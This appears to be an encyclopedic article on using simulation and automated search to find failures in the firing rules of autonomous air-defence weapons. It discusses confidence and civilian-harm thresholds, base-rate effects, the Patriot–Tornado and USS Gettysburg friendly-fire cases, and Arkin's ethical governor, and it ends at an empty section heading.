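# Automated search for failures in autonomous threat-response engagement rules

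## Engagement rules and why they are tested by automated search

An engagement rule is the set of conditions programmed into an autonomous weapon system that determine whether it fires, holds fire or hands the decision to a person. Such rules matter most in defences against missiles and drones, where a crew may have only seconds to act. Automated search tests a rule by generating simulated situations and running the weapon's software in each one. It steers the search towards situations in which the software fires or holds fire when it should not. Engineers then revise the rule and test it again.

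Engagement rules are easily confused with rules of engagement, which are a military authority's directives to its forces on when they may use force. The US Army's manual for military lawyers, *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), defines the American version as directives that set the circumstances and limits under which US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement". These directives are written for people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), for example, cover the actions of "US commanders and their forces". Unlike an officer, software cannot ask what a directive means, think about a case its drafters never imagined, or answer for the result, so somebody has to turn the directive into quantities that a computer can compare.

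The engagement rule can be stricter than the rules of engagement but never looser. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, makes this one of his conditions for using autonomous weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He adds that the law of armed conflict requires people, not weapons, to make legal judgments. On that view, a number in an engagement rule is a decision that a person made in advance, perhaps months before the shot. Warship combat systems already accept such decisions. A US Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to a function through which people manually enter "doctrine" that adjusts and selects the combat system's automatic reactions to threats.

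### An airfield beside a town

Take an invented system that guards an airfield beside a town. Its numbers come from no real weapon. It fires without asking anyone if three conditions hold together:

- the reported probability that a track is a hostile drone is at least 0.95 (a track is the sensors' running record of one moving object);
- expected civilian casualties from the interception are at most 0.1;
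- the track is less than 20 seconds away.

Otherwise it asks an operator.

The 0.95 is the rule's confidence threshold, the lowest reported probability at which it permits firing. The 0.1 is its proportionality threshold, the maximum expected civilian harm it allows to stop a drone. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. An interception with a one-in-ten chance of killing one bystander is exactly at the limit, as is one with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing ten. The 20-second condition leaves the decision to a person as long as there is time for a person to make it.

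### From detection to firing

Military writers call the steps that lead to a shot the detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School project, divides an air-defence engagement into four steps: sense, communicate, engage, and kill assessment, which checks whether the shot worked.

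At the invented airfield, the radar detects a small object three kilometres away, approaching at 50 metres per second, which puts it 60 seconds out. The radar opens a track and passes it to a classifier, a program trained to distinguish drones, birds and aircraft using radar and camera data. The classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that the object is a hostile drone. The rule then runs for the first time. Two of its three conditions fail or are uncertain, so the system prompts the operator for a decision.

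At 30 seconds the camera has a better view and the probability rises to 0.96. Another program estimates where the wreckage would fall and how many people are likely to be there, giving 0.04 expected casualties. The confidence and harm conditions are now met, but the time condition is not, so the decision stays with the operator. Suppose the operator is busy with a second screen and doesn't answer. Just after the object comes within 1,000 metres, all three conditions are met and the gun fires. The sensors then check whether the drone is down, and if it is still flying, the sequence starts again.

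The rule permits or blocks the gun's fire based only on the estimates it receives. If the object is a light aircraft but the classifier still reports 0.96, the rule will work as written and permit the shot. A useful test therefore has to include the sensors and the classifier as well as the rule. Testers call this combination the system under test.

A careful reader can find gaps in even this short rule without a computer. It does not cover the case where the operator refuses permission at 25 seconds and the object then crosses the 20-second line. It also sends a track at 0.94 with three seconds left to an operator who can do nothing useful with it. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense directive on such weapons, has a similar fallback. A system that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end it or obtain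 more operator input, which works when there is time for input. In a 2026 paper, the policy group ARI asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, arguing that an operator with less time would only rubber-stamp it. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include the airfield gun.

### Weapons that already fire this way

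For decades, ship, base and air defences have been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. ARI's examples include the Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries. According to CNAS, Aegis and Patriot were introduced in the 1980s with an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle. A crew can take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

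The case for automation rests partly on how badly people perform under pressure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes the shootdown to overload, because the commanders were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial air route, and he thinks better automation might have prevented it. But an automated system following a rule with a bad threshold could also have fired on the airliner.

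Older autonomous weapons had tight limits. Designers gave them a library of approved targets, and the weapons would attack only objects that matched it. Designers also limited the area and duration of a search. Even so, the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small missile that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

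The software has changed too. ARI describes Aegis and Patriot as running on if-then code, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify in full and trace afterwards. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own decision rules from examples, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. The airfield system uses both. Anyone can check its three if-then comparisons in a minute, but the 0.96 comes from a trained classifier, which nobody can check by reading.

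Counter-drone guns are the newest of these systems. In October 2026 a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force said that automated turrets with machine vision had shot down Russian strike drones, including the jet-powered Geran-5, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. The turrets carry machine guns and have a short range. The article does not specify whether a person approves each shot, so it is evidence of automatic detection and tracking in combat, but weaker evidence of automatic firing.

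Weapons that select targets without a person are now used well beyond defence. On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone, a small craft that resembles a model airplane, struck near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026, The New York Times) reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station and that it then selected its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. They cited its lack of an antenna, its commercial Nvidia minicomputer, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

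The finding comes from one side in a war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, notes in its summary of the report, *NYT* (2026), that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. This may not have been the first killing of its kind. A researcher whom Kramer quotes calls it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, but in June Small Wars Journal (2026) had already relayed a claim that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers.

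The Molniya is an attack weapon and the airfield gun is not, but both use a stored description of a target and strike without a person intervening. Published accounts of the Molniya mention nothing in its software like the airfield's second condition, the limit on civilian harm.

British defence officials are also considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no such requirement, although officials often cite a human in the loop as American policy.

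### What simulation and search add

People usually test a rule by writing down situations and checking the response. They can raise some questions that no computer would raise unprompted. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which deals with defences against drones, specialists from several disciplines build a scenario together because some breaches of the rule of law come to light only when lawyers and engineers examine the same case.

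People write dozens of test scenarios, perhaps hundreds, but there are far more possible combinations of conditions. A situation at the airfield might vary in ten ways: the object's type, speed, height and heading, the position of the sun, rain, the number of people in the nearest street, the state of the radar, whether the object's identification signal works, and what else is flying. If each has five possible settings, there are 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten live trials a day, testing them all would take about 2,700 years. Live trials also cannot put real bystanders under falling wreckage or a real passenger aircraft in front of the gun.

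A simulator removes the danger and most of the cost. It needs a scenario, meaning one situation specified fully enough to run. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes scenarios for drones that search an area for a target. These specify the starting position and path of everything that moves, the environment, the sensors on board, and deliberate disturbances. Testers can repeat a run exactly or with one detail changed. Because they decide whether the object is a drone or a light aircraft, they can also tell whether a shot at it was wrong.

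Even at one minute per run, a single computer would need more than 18 years to test all ten million combinations. Five settings also cover a continuous variable such as the sun's angle only coarsely, so the tests can miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is within two degrees of the aircraft. Random sampling is not limited to fixed settings, but if one scenario in 100,000 ends in a wrong shot, finding the first takes 100,000 runs on average.

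Automated search uses the result of each run to choose the next. In an invented example, the computer begins with a light aircraft coming in to land at noon in clear weather. The classifier reports a probability of 0.12 that it is a hostile drone, and the rule correctly holds fire. The search then moves the sun low behind the aircraft, and the probability rises to 0.41. This is still far from a failure but closer, so the search keeps the low sun and tries adding other changes. Switching off the aircraft's identification signal raises the probability to 0.78. Adding a lower approach over the edge of the town raises it to 0.96, and the gun fires at a plane with two people in it. The estimate of civilian harm doesn't prevent this, because it assumes the target is an unmanned drone and counts only people on the ground. A tester who changed only one of these three conditions at a time would have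 seen the rule hold fire in every run.

The search has found a counterexample, a scenario in which the system breaks a stated requirement. Such scenarios are also worth looking for deliberately because an adversary who finds a gap in a rule will exploit it again. The Pentagon's directive requires confidence that autonomous weapons will work as expected against adaptive adversaries.

The search results depend on the simulator's accuracy. If it renders glare inaccurately, the search may find failures that no real camera would produce and miss real ones. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), on civil drones, warns that simulation tests often leave out subtle details of the environment because thinking of them takes expertise in satellite positioning signals. Scenario testing has advanced furthest for self-driving cars, and *AutonomyLens*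 (2026) argues that methods built around road networks and traffic rules transfer poorly to the air and the sea, which have little comparable structure.

In the 2000s, military researchers in the United States and Singapore used evolutionary algorithms to search for enemy tactics that would defeat a plan in a simulated battle, a method they called automated red teaming. In the 2010s, engineers working on a new aircraft collision-avoidance system developed adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its ASIMOV programme in 2024 to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is for an autonomous system.

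Few tests of real firing rules have been published, probably in large part because of secrecy. The American standing rules of engagement are classified, according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, and the exact thresholds at which a weapon will fire would be even more useful to an enemy. Most of the evidence on automated search therefore comes from aircraft collision avoidance, underwater vehicles and military simulation, where failures differ from a wrong shot and are often easier to define.

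## Confidence thresholds

The airfield rule's confidence threshold is a reported probability of 0.95 that a track is hostile. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on the tracks that engineers used to test the classifier and on how many hostile objects are actually present. Lawyers ask whether there is doubt about a target, and no treaty gives doubt a numerical value.

### Scores, probabilities and doubt

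A classifier computes a raw score for each type of object it knows, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The rescaled scores look like probabilities, but they do not necessarily match how often the classifier is correct. For example, a classifier can assign a 0.95 score for "hostile" to every track in a group when only three in four are hostile.

Engineers check whether a classifier's confidence scores are accurate by comparing them with known answers. They might collect 200 test tracks that scored close to 0.95 and count the hostile drones among them. If there are 190, the classifier is calibrated at that level, because 95% of those tracks are hostile. If there are only 150, it is overconfident, and the engineers can make the software report 0.75 whenever the raw score is 0.95. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. One that reported 0.5 for every track in a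 test where half the tracks were hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the crew distinguish hostile tracks from the rest.

The legal idea of doubt comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but customary law requires it to distinguish military targets from civilians.

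None of these articles contains a percentage. Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that the law does not demand absolute certainty. Attackers must make a reasonable, good-faith assessment using the information they have or should have at the time. States differ on how much doubt should prevent an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule in Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains after that assessment.

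### Whether a number can stand for doubt

The argument for a numerical threshold is that software needs a value to compare against in an if-then rule, and people can inspect and test a written value. Officers have thresholds too, but nobody can inspect them, and human judgement can be badly wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

The main objection is that the same error rate can be acceptable in one place and intolerable in another. In a Lieber Institute article, Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it flies over five armoured vehicles and 100 school buses, it will pick out about five of the vehicles and ten of the buses, so two-thirds of its targets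 will be buses. Over an area with no buses, the same drone makes none of these mistakes.

Trumbull's remedies do not change the classifier. The commander can send the drone out at night, when buses are empty, to reduce the harm from a mistake. The commander can also keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked, so that it sees fewer of them. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold months earlier does not know when or where the drone will fly.

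Article 57 raises a separate difficulty because it concerns the effort made to verify a target as well as the evidence obtained. If a camera could have watched the object for ten more seconds without danger to the airfield, a score of 0.95 does not excuse firing early. A threshold can reasonably set the score below which the system never fires, but the duty to look again still applies above it.

### What 0.95 means at the airfield

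Suppose engineers calibrated the airfield's classifier on a test set in which half the tracks were hostile drones. This is sensible, since a realistic set would contain hardly any. At the airfield, only one track in 1,000 is a hostile drone, and the rest are birds, hobby drones and light aircraft.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

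1. In the test set, hostile and harmless tracks are equally common, so the odds before the classifier reports are 1 to 1.
2. A report of 0.95 makes the odds 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1. A hostile track is therefore 19 times likelier than a harmless one to receive this report.
3. At the airfield the odds start at 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 19 gives 19 to 999.
4. The probability that the track is hostile is 19 ÷ (19 + 999), or about 1.9%.

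In an example with 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile drones and 99,900 are harmless. If 19% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones receive a reported confidence of 0.95, a gun that fired at every track with that score would fire at 19 hostile drones and 999 harmless tracks.

When one track in 1,000 is hostile, the odds that a given track is hostile start at 1 to 999. A 95% probability requires odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence must be 19 × 999, or 18,981, times more likely to come from a hostile track than from a harmless one. On the test set, where half the tracks are hostile, evidence that strong would produce a score of about 0.99995. A few hundred test tracks are too few to show that such a score is calibrated.

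| Share of tracks that are hostile | True probability when the system reports 0.95 | How many times likelier the evidence must be from a hostile track for a true 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 19 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 1,881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 18,981 |

The calculation applies to a track that scores exactly at the threshold, and a higher score is stronger evidence. It also assumes that the airfield's birds and light aircraft look like those in the test set and differ only in number.

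A system can still identify hostile tracks when the base rate is low by combining several kinds of evidence, such as the shape in the camera, the flight path and the reply to an identification signal. If each piece of evidence is 19 times as likely to appear when a track is hostile as when it is not, and their errors are independent, the factors multiply. Three of them raise the probability that a track at the airfield is hostile to 87%, and four raise it to 99%. Engineers can also enter the base rate into the software, which would then report 1.9% instead of 95%. But someone has to estimate that base rate, and it can change within the hour.

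### How complex surroundings break the threshold

During a raid, one track in ten near the airfield might be hostile. A track reported at 0.95 confidence would then have a 68% chance of being hostile, compared with 1.9% on a quiet afternoon, yet the rule treats both reports the same. A local drone-racing event would lower the probability by adding many small, fast and harmless objects.

Unfamiliar objects cause a different error. A classifier that knows only drones, birds and aircraft must divide its probability among those three, even when the object is a weather balloon. Its calibration on familiar objects does not show how it will score the balloon. Cruz and colleagues list faulty, old or meaningless training data among the hazards of AI in air defence. In their analysis of a ship defending itself, poor training data can let an attack through or cause the ship to attack something that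 is not hostile. The Lieber Institute article also considers weapons that keep learning after activation. Their behaviour may change without human input, so an earlier calibration may no longer apply.

Multiplying the odds from separate sensors overstates confidence when the sensors share an error. Suppose two cameras face the same low sun and each mistakenly identifies an object as a light aircraft with 0.95 confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. Software that treats the cameras as independent will multiply 19 by 19 and report more than 0.99, even though the second camera only repeated the first one's mistake and added no evidence.

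Tracking software can also assign a correct identification to the wrong object. For example, a hostile drone with a confidence score of 0.97 might cross the path of a light aircraft. If the radar briefly merges the two and the software swaps their labels when they separate, the light aircraft gets the drone's score. Recalibrating the classifier would not help, because it classified the drone correctly.

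More time would expose many of these mistakes, but a fast target leaves little. If the airfield's drone flew three times as fast, at 150 metres per second, it would be only 20 seconds away when the radar detected it. The rule would then send almost nothing to the operator, and the gun could fire after the first confident report, before another arrived.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery had identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry.

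According to the inquiry, Patriot recognised hostile missiles by a list of criteria, which serves the same purpose as a confidence threshold. The criteria included the flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado met every criterion. Its angle and speed as it began descending towards the base fitted the missile profile, and it did not answer the challenge. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

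The board first criticized the rule that the crew had followed. The Patriot computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were therefore "very broad". The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

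Equipment also failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery could also have used an older, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely on its own, although its crew still made the decision to fire.

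Their training made that decision more likely, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The published approach routes were also drawn without regard to where the Patriot batteries stood. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause.

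The rule should have allowed for the equipment failure, because IFF failures were common. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Silence is weak evidence of hostility if friendly aircraft are often silent. The board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in Iraq, which it put at about 4,000 to 1. If, for illustration, one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to answer and no enemy missile ever answered, that ratio would mean 40 silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

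The number of flights is only a rough measure of how many chances Patriot had to misidentify a friendly aircraft, since several batteries could detect the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 Patriot units made possibly millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very unlikely error to occur. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

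The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. More control has limited value, since a crew had already made the decision to fire on the Tornado, and an operator who sees only the computer's label cannot easily correct it. The crew needed information from other sources. The board also called for better data sharing between air defences, a repair of the encrypted IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

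The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. These included an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and closer coordination of airspace. The Americans were responsible for changes to Patriot, and British liaison officers were to follow them up. Neither published summary records whether the US Army narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the full American report is classified.

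### USS Gettysburg

In late December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

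The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching at the carrier group. The Houthis had fired drones and missiles that night, sooner than the crew expected. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system showed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly". This was a human base-rate error, because anyone who thinks no friendly aircraft are left in the air will need very little evidence to conclude that an unknown track is a missile.

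On the night USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the systems that might have exposed errors in one another were all degraded. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF failed intermittently, sometimes showing old data and sometimes not matching its replies to the radar picture shared between ships. The sailors on watch did not know it was malfunctioning, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

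Poor preparation made matters worse. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air-defence plan had not been fully approved, and some units never received it. Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch did not give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute.

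Investigators mainly blamed the ship's captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes, all human: too little joint training, too little forceful backup from the captain's crew, and a lack of cohesion across the group.

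The repairs suggest that this list is too short. Navy officers told reporters that the fault in the connection between IFF and other systems affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis, which the Gettysburg uses. The Navy replaced the captain about a month after the incident, and The War Zone also reports 15 new training initiatives. Better training might have led the crew to question the IFF data, but it would not have repaired the software. An automatic engagement rule on any affected ship could have received the same bad data.

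It is unclear whether the Gettysburg's own firing criteria were also at fault. The Navy blacked out much of the report, and the published accounts do not give the criteria the system or the crew used to identify the jets as missiles. These accounts describe a captain's decision to fire, so the case is better evidence about identification than about automatic firing.

Neither shootdown was a case of doubt under Articles 50 and 52, because those articles protect civilians and civilian objects, not friendly warplanes. But an airliner whose transponder has failed poses much the same technical problem.

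### Later cases

In later cases in Kuwait and Denmark, people rather than automatic rules decided to fire. In March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iranian drones were entering its airspace. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired at them by mistake, according to a US official cited in NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

The Danish case may have involved a civilian aircraft. On September 28, 2025, soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots at the Borris firing range shot at what they believed was a drone. Flight-tracking data showed a passenger plane passing at 2,800 metres. The army first said its soldiers had fired about ten minutes later, at an object 150 to 200 metres above the range. Witnesses disagreed, and the defence minister ordered a new report. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*,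 the report's main admission is that the soldiers fired earlier than the army had stated, possibly while the airliner was passing.

The Danish dispute depended on when a few shots were fired. Investigators of an automated gun would also need to know which track it fired at, what probability the classifier reported, and which sensor readings produced that probability.

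## Proportionality thresholds

The airfield rule's limit of 0.1 expected civilian deaths stands in for a legal rule that contains no figures.

### The legal rule

The proportionality rule is part of both Additional Protocol I and customary law. It forbids an attack when the attacker expects incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that, alone or together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". According to Zając (2023), the Protocol states the rule in four places in nearly the same words. One of them covers attacks already under way, which the attacker may have to cancel or suspend.

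The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that proportionality, like doubt, depends on what the attacker could know beforehand. If the airfield gun fires on a sound estimate of 0.04 expected deaths and the wreckage kills a cyclist, the death does not make the shot unlawful. A crew that fired without checking whether anyone was on the road would not be excused because the road turned out to be empty. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, distinguishes whether the commander deserves blame, which depends on the evidence available at the time, from whether the harm and the benefit were in fact justly distributed, which depends on the outcome.

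The requirement that military advantage be "concrete and direct" rules out speculative benefits. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which Zając quotes, limits this advantage to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces, so general damage to the enemy's economy does not count.

The word "excessive" leaves attackers a wide margin. Zając imagines an attack that kills three enemy soldiers and incidentally kills two civilians. He thinks it might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting and wrong in most other places, but almost certainly lawful in both. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets an even looser standard, making an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues on moral grounds that soldiers should hold back from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Anyone who codes a limit on civilian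 harm has to choose between these standards, and Haque's gives a much lower limit.

### Other meanings of proportionality

Engineers sometimes implement a different idea under the name "proportionality". *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, defines it as avoiding more force than the military objective requires. The shortest burst that can stop a drone meets this definition even if the drone falls on a crowded market and kills 30 people, though that harm may still be excessive. A burst ten times too long over open sea fails the definition, but it harms no civilians, so it cannot break the proportionality rule.

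Attackers have a separate legal duty to keep civilian harm as low as is feasible, even when the harm would not be excessive. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers therefore give this duty its own formula in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*. If the airfield gun could wait three seconds and drop the drone in a field instead of on a road, meeting the 0.1 limit would not justify firing now.

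Proportionality has another meaning in policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. In debates about going to war, it concerns whether the war's aims justify its total harm. The rule for attacks binds both sides, whoever started the war, so a good reason for fighting does not raise the limit for attacking the airfield.

### From the rule to a number

Armed forces predict civilian harm through collateral damage estimation, which forecasts what a particular weapon will do to the people and buildings around a particular target at a particular time. For the airfield's first interception, the software put the expected deaths at 0.04. It might have reached that figure like this:

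| Where the wreckage lands | Probability | People there | Chance that each one dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 0.90 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Road | 0.08 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Houses | 0.02 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Every figure in the table is an estimate. Even the standard measure of a bomb's accuracy, the circular error probable, is only the radius within which half the bombs fall, and it gives no limit on how far away the other half can land. Chapa puts it at about 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War and 25 feet for laser-guided bombs in Vietnam.

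Planners can decide whether a strike may proceed by comparing the estimated civilian deaths with a limit. The best-known limit is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a number of civilian deaths that planners set according to the military advantage they expect from a strike. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, states that a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval or further legal checks if the predicted deaths fall below this value. The United States and some of its allies have used cutoff values, including in the campaign against Islamic State. Dorsey also cites a report in +972 Magazine in which an Israeli operator said that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if the strike killed 20 civilians.

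A cutoff value determines who must approve a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful, since even one civilian death can be excessive if the target has no military value. A strike above the cutoff goes to a senior officer, who may still approve it. At the airfield, nobody has time to consult a senior officer about a drone 20 seconds away, so the cutoff alone determines whether the system fires.

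Kwik and colleagues write the legal test as a fraction. If H is the expected civilian harm and A the expected military advantage, an attack is lawful when

H ÷ A ≤ p,

where p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The airfield rule has no A in it. Its limit of 0.1 already assumes one value for stopping a drone, whatever the drone is doing. Say that value is 1, which makes p equal to 0.1. If a small surveillance drone is worth only 0.2, its limit should be 0.02, and the shot with 0.04 expected deaths would fail. A drone carrying explosives towards an occupied barracks might be worth 10, with a limit of one expected death. The arithmetic is trivial, but nobody has a unit for A. Kwik and colleagues make no claim that engineers could build such a system, only that a programmer could write the rule down.

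### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and two colleagues demonstrated a program that applies coded limits before a weapon fires. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons, and runs four checks.

1. The robot must have identified the target with enough confidence, measured against a threshold that people set before the mission.
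2. The attack must not break any prohibition, such as those on striking hospitals, cultural property or anything outside the mission area.
3. At least one obligation must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Otherwise the governor blocks the attack.
4. The harm must be acceptable. The governor takes the most effective weapon, tries every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition and keeps the one that does the least damage. If that damage is still too great for the target's importance, it moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

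A table defines how much collateral damage is too great, based on the target's importance from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies low damage, a 3 or 4 justifies medium damage and a 5 justifies high damage. Arkin's group stressed that these values were hypothetical, and they ran the governor only in simulation.

In one run, an armed drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack at the second check without assessing proportionality.

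In the harder convoy case, the drone carries Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs and has spotted enemy vehicles in an area where it may attack. A hospital is a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The order to engage convoys applies, and no prohibition covers the convoy itself. In the group's invented weapon data, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and the bomb has a 90% chance, so the governor starts with the bomb.

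The drone rejects every release position that would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited. It also rejects those that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify so many deaths. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill whoever is in the taxi. The drone attacks because no position removes the risk to civilians completely and the table allows limited damage for a target of this kind.

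The governor filters out the worst options and records which constraint blocked an attack, so an engineer can trace a refusal. Its weighing of lives is much less reliable. Arkin's group rated the convoy's importance at 2 but also described it as moderate. If moderate means 3, the limit rises from low to medium damage, though nothing about the convoy has changed. Zając similarly objects that all such tables replace an argument over what "excessive" means with one over what "moderate" and "substantial" mean.

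In the weapon data, the bomb damages structures within 500 feet and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. An apartment building 600 feet away would therefore pass the structural check even though its residents were well inside the lethal radius, and only an accurate casualty count would protect them. The governor's search covers weapons, firing patterns and release positions but not delaying the strike, which the duty to minimise harm might require if the convoy would soon drive clear of the taxi.

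The convoy example has stayed in use longer than the prototype. Arkin and colleagues reuse it as a test case in their work on scoring the readiness of autonomous weapons.

### What the airfield's limit misses

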